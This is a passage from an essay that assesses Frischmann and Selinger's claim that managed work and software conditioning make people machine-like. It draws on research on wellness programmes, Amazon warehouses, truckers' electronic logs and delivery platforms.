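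Employers may also have simpler reasons for keeping the programmes. Jones and colleagues suggest that some employers believe the programmes save money, that firms use them to attract and keep staff, and that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 allowed larger financial incentives. Tamara Nopper, interviewed for Data & Society's *What's at Stake in Wellness Capitalism*, says the industry has grown on the story that everybody benefits.

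For years employers had good reason to believe that story. In 2010 Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song combined the results of earlier studies and reported large savings. Baicker and Song later ran the BJ's trial and found no savings. The Illinois data help explain the difference, since employees who chose to take part were already spending $1,384 a year less on medical care than those who did not. Older studies that compared the two groups therefore counted participants' existing better health as an effect of the programmes.

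This pattern also complicates the idea of training. Fleming argues in *Health lifestyles at work* that critics who see only managerial control overlook how social position affects who takes part. At Illinois, the lowest-paid employees were more likely to stay out. A programme that mostly attracts people with healthy habits has fewer habits to change. But it can still shift costs onto poorer and sicker colleagues who miss the rewards, and Hull and Pasquale's complaint about this is better founded.

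Till's *Creating "automatic subjects"* (2019) comes closest to Frischmann and Selinger's fear of machine-like people. Till examined what the Apple Watch's designers and the vendors of two wellness programmes said about their products, and concluded that they aim to make users respond automatically to prompts. He says he is describing their aim and does not claim that they achieve it.

### Taylorism outside employment

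Frischmann and Selinger extend Taylor's logic beyond paid work, mentioning driving, child care and exercise as activities that software could manage. Oral Roberts University only partly fits that description, because it measured its students and set them a target of 150 minutes of raised heart rate but let them choose the exercise.

Frischmann and Selinger's most developed example is the "I agree" button on websites and apps. Software companies first used it for programs sold in boxes, which would not install until the customer clicked. The click gives the company a record of consent that courts generally accept, while the terms sit on another page where they don't slow anyone down. Designers study click rates and eye movements to minimise the time and attention users spend, and Frischmann and Selinger compare this to Taylor's time-and-motion studies. Users learn to click without thinking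 and do the same on phones and smart televisions. Frischmann and Selinger fear that users will eventually stop deliberating in situations that call for it.

Frischmann and Selinger present much of this as hypothesis. They found few published studies on the design of contract pages and relied partly on conversations with designers and lawyers. They also consider the objection that people never read the small print on mortgages either. They reply that a borrower at least thinks about the price, whereas a free app has no visible price.

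Frischmann and Selinger agree that it is rational to accept online terms at once, because the terms are long, hard to understand and not negotiable, but they argue that a person can act rationally and still be following a script. If so, a researcher cannot tell from the click alone whether the button has conditioned people or they are sensibly saving time. To find out, the researcher would have to offer the same people terms that are short, negotiable and worth reading, and see whether they still click straight through.

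## Whether managed workers come to act like machines

Frischmann and Selinger set out a two-step test for machine-like behaviour in chapters 10 and 11. An observer first finds out, by experiment or thought experiment, whether people in some setting behave like simple machines, so that machines could replace them without the loss of anything significant. If they do, the observer then judges whether the setting harms them. Frischmann and Selinger compare a positive result at the first step to a yellow traffic light, because it is a reason to look closer but not yet to object.

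### The test and the call centre

Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer. The computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Frischmann and Selinger reverse the test and ask when an observer would mistake the person for a machine.

Frischmann and Selinger compare people with a simple machine that gives predictable, scripted responses to stimuli. They sketch four versions of the test, on arithmetic, random numbers, rationality and common sense. Someone who multiplies as fast as a calculator would pass the arithmetic version, and Frischmann and Selinger see nothing wrong with that. They care more about rationality and common sense. A simple machine always picks the option that best serves its goal, while context, bias and principle sway people. The machine also lacks the everyday knowledge that helps an ordinary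 adult cope with a surprise.

Frischmann and Selinger's example from working life is a call centre (pp. 182–183). In May 2014 a *New York Times* writer described a phone call to American Express in which the agent seemed to be a computer. The writer rang back, asked about it, and dropped the theory after learning that the agent was in India. American Express later confirmed that the agent was human. One explanation was that English was the agent's second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the call centre may be so tightly scripted that anyone working there sounds like a machine.

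They don't have the script, so this remains a guess. Another story in their book suggests a different explanation. Judges at an annual contest based on Turing's test three times mistook a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay for a computer. At least one judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Such a mistake may come from the observer's expectations and have little to do with how the person behaves.

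### Three meanings of conditioning

Even when a worker really does act like a machine, it is still unclear what the job has done to the person. Frischmann and Selinger distinguish between settings in which people *are* indistinguishable from machines and settings in which they *become* so and stay that way after they leave. The word "conditioning" can blur this difference because it can mean that the job allows only scripted behaviour, that the worker loses a skill, or that the worker's habits and preferences change outside the job. In the strict sense, conditioning is only a lasting change of habits or preferences.

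The example of a warehouse picker whose scanner directs her item by item shows how much these claims differ. The example is not Frischmann and Selinger's own.

| Claim | What it would mean for the picker | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted work | She goes to the shelf on the screen, scans the item and moves to the next, with no say over order or pace | Watching the job |
| Lost skill | She no longer knows where the stock is, and cannot plan a route when the scanner fails | Testing her before and after, or against pickers who work from paper lists |
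| Changed habits | On her day off she follows prompts more readily than she did before she took the job | Testing her away from work, and again after she leaves, alongside similar people who never did the job |

A warehouse worker could follow a scanner's instructions for years and still dislike taking orders. She could also forget the layout of the shelves and be the same person at home.

### Scripted work

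Amazon's warehouses provide good evidence of scripted work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports two years of research in which Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. According to the online discussions, Amazon expects a new picker to handle more than 200 items an hour, or about one every 18 seconds, and 420 in peak season, or about one every nine seconds. By Taylor's account, Schmidt carried a far heavier load every 31 seconds. Workers who miss Amazon's rate risk discipline or dismissal.

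The system records which item and shelf a worker has scanned and how long she takes between scans. It can count what workers call "direct" labour, such as stowing, picking and packing, but not "indirect" labour, such as clearing empty totes or training newcomers. A worker who trains others told Cheon that she looks idle on the computer until she enters a code to explain herself. Even at Amazon, some of the work is not comprehensible in the language of computation. Most of the interviewees had done more than one kind of job, so the same person may follow a tight script in one role and use her own judgment in another.

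Amazon's newer warehouses seem to leave less room for judgment. *Inside the great deprofessionalisation* (Dunn, 2026), a review of the journalist Sarah O'Connor's book *We Are Not Machines*, reports that a ten-hour shift once involved walking as much as ten miles. Now robots bring the shelves, and the worker stands still and moves objects from shelf to box as a screen directs. An Amazon manager points out that this spares people's feet, but O'Connor found the work "faster, lonelier, and more monotonous", and some workers delete the clock from their screens to avoid watching the minutes. They still have the job because no affordable robot hand can do it as well. Amazon therefore can't yet replace them without losing dexterity, but dexterity is not what Frischmann and Selinger want to protect.

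Delivery work fits the description less well. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) summarises research showing that platforms hold a lot of data about couriers but give them few instructions they can act on. Couriers choose more by how far and how urgent a job feels than by the shortest distance. A simple machine would minimise the distance, so the couriers would count as human under the rationality version of the test. Management also differs between platforms. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, cites an ethnography in which couriers for the delivery app Wolt found its management less harsh than Uber's.

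Cheon recruited her interviewees from forums where workers swap complaints and tips, so they may be more critical or more inventive than most workers. Their accounts are still good evidence of what the job requires. They are much weaker evidence of lost skill, which nobody measured, and provide little evidence of how the workers behave at home.

### Lost skills

Frischmann and Selinger warn that outsourcing, by which they mean handing a task to another person or a device, can lead to deskilling. People who outsource a task habitually may forget how to do it or lose the motivation to learn. Satellite navigation is one of their main examples. One of them asked on Facebook and Twitter what a woman should do if a taxi had left her at the wrong address. Many people suggested ordering an Uber, and several had commented before anyone was surprised that nobody had suggested asking for help.

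Workers can stop needing a skill without losing it. London makes its licensed cab drivers memorise the city's streets, which usually takes years. A driver who follows a phone can start work without that knowledge. Satellite navigation has therefore made the licensed drivers' knowledge less valuable, but they still have it, and the new drivers never had it.

Frischmann and Selinger rely mostly on other writers' warnings as evidence that navigation skills decline, such as the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Sean Kelly's complaint that GPS "trivializes the art of navigation". They also print a good objection from a reader of their draft. The reader's mother never drove on highways, but the reader uses GPS to make long trips she would not otherwise risk, and she may develop her common sense in new ways. Frischmann and Selinger's larger argument is that technology could leave people without any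 common sense. Technology would have to solve every everyday problem for this to happen, and they concede that their argument is missing a step between solving some problems and solving all of them.

Karen Levy's research on truckers, which Frischmann and Selinger cite, provides better evidence about an occupation. She later developed it into a book, *Data Driven*, which draws on fieldwork at trade shows, in law offices and in truck-stop bars. Its main subject is the electronic logging device, which American regulators require in trucks to record drivers' hours and prevent accidents caused by fatigue. According to a review in Phenomenal World (2022), the devices replaced paper logs that drivers and companies had long used to get round the limits on working time. Levy shows that they also give managers more control over drivers. The devices appear to undermine truckers' skills and autonomy,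 and have not made drivers less tired or accidents less common.

Like the students' exercise journal, the paper log let the user decide what to write. A student who exaggerated her jogging hurt nobody, but a trucker who underreported his hours could endanger everyone on the road, and the company gained from the false entry too. Discretion is less useful to a worker when someone more powerful has an interest in how she uses it.

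Levy's fieldwork supports the claim that monitoring reduces autonomy. It supports the claim about skill less directly, because interviews and observation cannot measure how well a driver plans a trip. It also does not show that drivers' habits change off the road. O'Connor's translators are a similar case. Dunn reports that they now spend their time quickly checking machine translations, which they find stressful and less rewarding. They still know both languages, but their clients need less of that knowledge.

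### Changed habits

None of these researchers tested whether managed work changes people after they leave it, and Frischmann and Selinger do not claim to have done so. They ask whether the effects of a constraining environment are "transitory or lasting", and explore the question with a thought experiment in which people in a redesigned office or factory always make the rational choice and continue to do so elsewhere. They warn against assuming that this would be bad, since better decisions might be in the workers' own interest.

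Selinger spoke more directly about real workplaces in a 2018 interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove. He complained of jobs that treat people like automatons, and mentioned reports that Amazon workers urinated into bottles because they were afraid of being rebuked for taking breaks. If the reports were right, they are evidence of cruelty, but they count against the idea that the workers had been conditioned. The workers still wanted to take breaks and were held back by fear of a penalty, which their employer would not have needed to threaten if it had changed their preferences.

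The rationality version of the test cannot distinguish fear from conditioning either. Frischmann and Selinger quote the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who notes that models of rational choice best fit those in very constrained situations, such as subsistence farmers and animals surrounded by predators. The farmer fits the model because a mistake could ruin her, not because hardship has turned her into a machine, and she might choose quite differently after a good harvest.

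### Workers who game the system

Workers' evasions also suggest that they are constrained rather than conditioned. *'The Boring and the Tedious'* (2025) reports that Indian delivery workers mark themselves as arrived before they reach a restaurant or customer because the app's estimates allow too little time for slow kitchens, traffic and bad maps. Amazon workers have what they call "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system. People who do this understand the system and have their own aims. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* adds that platform workers still resist, though algorithmic management makes this harder by replacing supervisors with impersonal commands.

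Two reviewers think Frischmann and Selinger neglect people's capacity to resist. Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, objects that their image of a slippery slope hides both this capacity and the businesses that profit from the slide. The mathematician James Bradley, in *Book Reviews* (2019), notes that they mention a basic human resistance to manipulation but never develop the point. He also faults them for ignoring existing research on the effects of internet use.

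The best reply is that workers can game a system without rejecting it. Cheon and Erickson draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where the workers made a game of beating their quotas. Neither pay nor coercion fully explained how hard they worked at it. They enjoyed winning, and the company got the extra output. Cheon and Erickson find a similar mix of resistance and consent at Amazon, where the tricks workers described mostly help keep productivity high. They think the company is unlikely to stop these tricks.

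Burawoy's game comes closest to Frischmann and Selinger's fear that technology conditions people "to want to obey". A worker who enjoys beating the rate has adopted the company's goal. But workers invented the game themselves, which no simple machine could do, and they may lose interest in it as soon as they change jobs.

### Routine, pay and injury

Almost any routine work would turn the light yellow. A pharmacist should count tablets the same way every time, and a machine could take over the counting without loss. Frischmann and Selinger can answer that this is why they added a second step, but that step needs a standard of harm. They come closest to giving one when they quote the economist E. F. Schumacher, who thought that work should let people develop their faculties, join others in a common task and produce the goods a decent life requires. By that standard, Amazon's robotic warehouses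 are worse than the old ones, because workers solve fewer problems and spend more time alone. Counting tablets does the pharmacist no harm by the same standard, because it is a small part of her job.

Many workers would put pay and safety first. *OpenCourier* (2025), which proposes delivery platforms owned by local communities, summarises research on existing platforms. According to that research, couriers have little influence over their pay or which jobs they get, and higher rates at busy times encourage them to work longer hours even when this risks their health. These conditions would be harmful even if nobody mistook a courier for a machine. Frischmann and Selinger admit on page 14 that they give little attention to inequality and mention job losses from automation only indirectly, and they say these omissions matter.

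Frischmann and Selinger's thought experiment is set in a workplace where productivity and safety have presumably improved and nobody forces anyone to stay. This isolates the question of dehumanisation, but it removes the pressures that make people obey in real workplaces. An American Affairs review essay on Levy's book describes many new truckers as, in effect, indentured servants of their employers. Cheon and Erickson cite research suggesting that this kind of monitoring works particularly well on people who are not used to stable employment and have no other job to go to. Such people may follow every instruction without any change in character.

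Frischmann and Selinger could reply that machine-like work is a cause of low pay. Employers can more easily replace workers whose jobs require little judgment, and *OpenCourier* notes that automation can isolate workers and so weaken collective bargaining. This is a good reply, but on this account machine-like work matters because of its effect on wages and bargaining power, and a union could make the same complaint without any theory of what it means to be human.

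### Shirkers and the value of being human

Frischmann and Selinger also claim that treating people as shirkers makes them shirk. Amazon does treat its workers this way when it tracks "time off task" and leaves a trainer to explain why she looks idle. Yet the workers in Cheon and Erickson's study mostly used their tricks to keep up their output. And the Midvale machinists limited their output for sound financial reasons, not out of a habit they had learned from suspicious managers.

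Giving workers more autonomy has had some success. Dunn recalls that the British bookshop chain Waterstones recovered after James Daunt let store managers choose their own stock, and reports that O'Connor found better results in social care where workers had more autonomy. These cases fit the claim about shirking but don't prove it. The store managers may have done better because they knew their customers better than head office did.

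Frischmann and Selinger's whole argument rests on an appeal to "the value of being human". Ignas Kalpokas found the book persuasive, but in his LSE review he calls its proposal for a "new humanism" abstract and underdeveloped. What the appeal implies for paid work depends largely on where that value lies. A picker who still has her judgment and free will when she clocks off has lost nothing if the value lies in having them. But if it lies in using them, following a screen for ten hours a day is a loss even if the job has not changed her at all. Frischmann and Selinger could object to such work on that ground without having to show that it conditions anyone.
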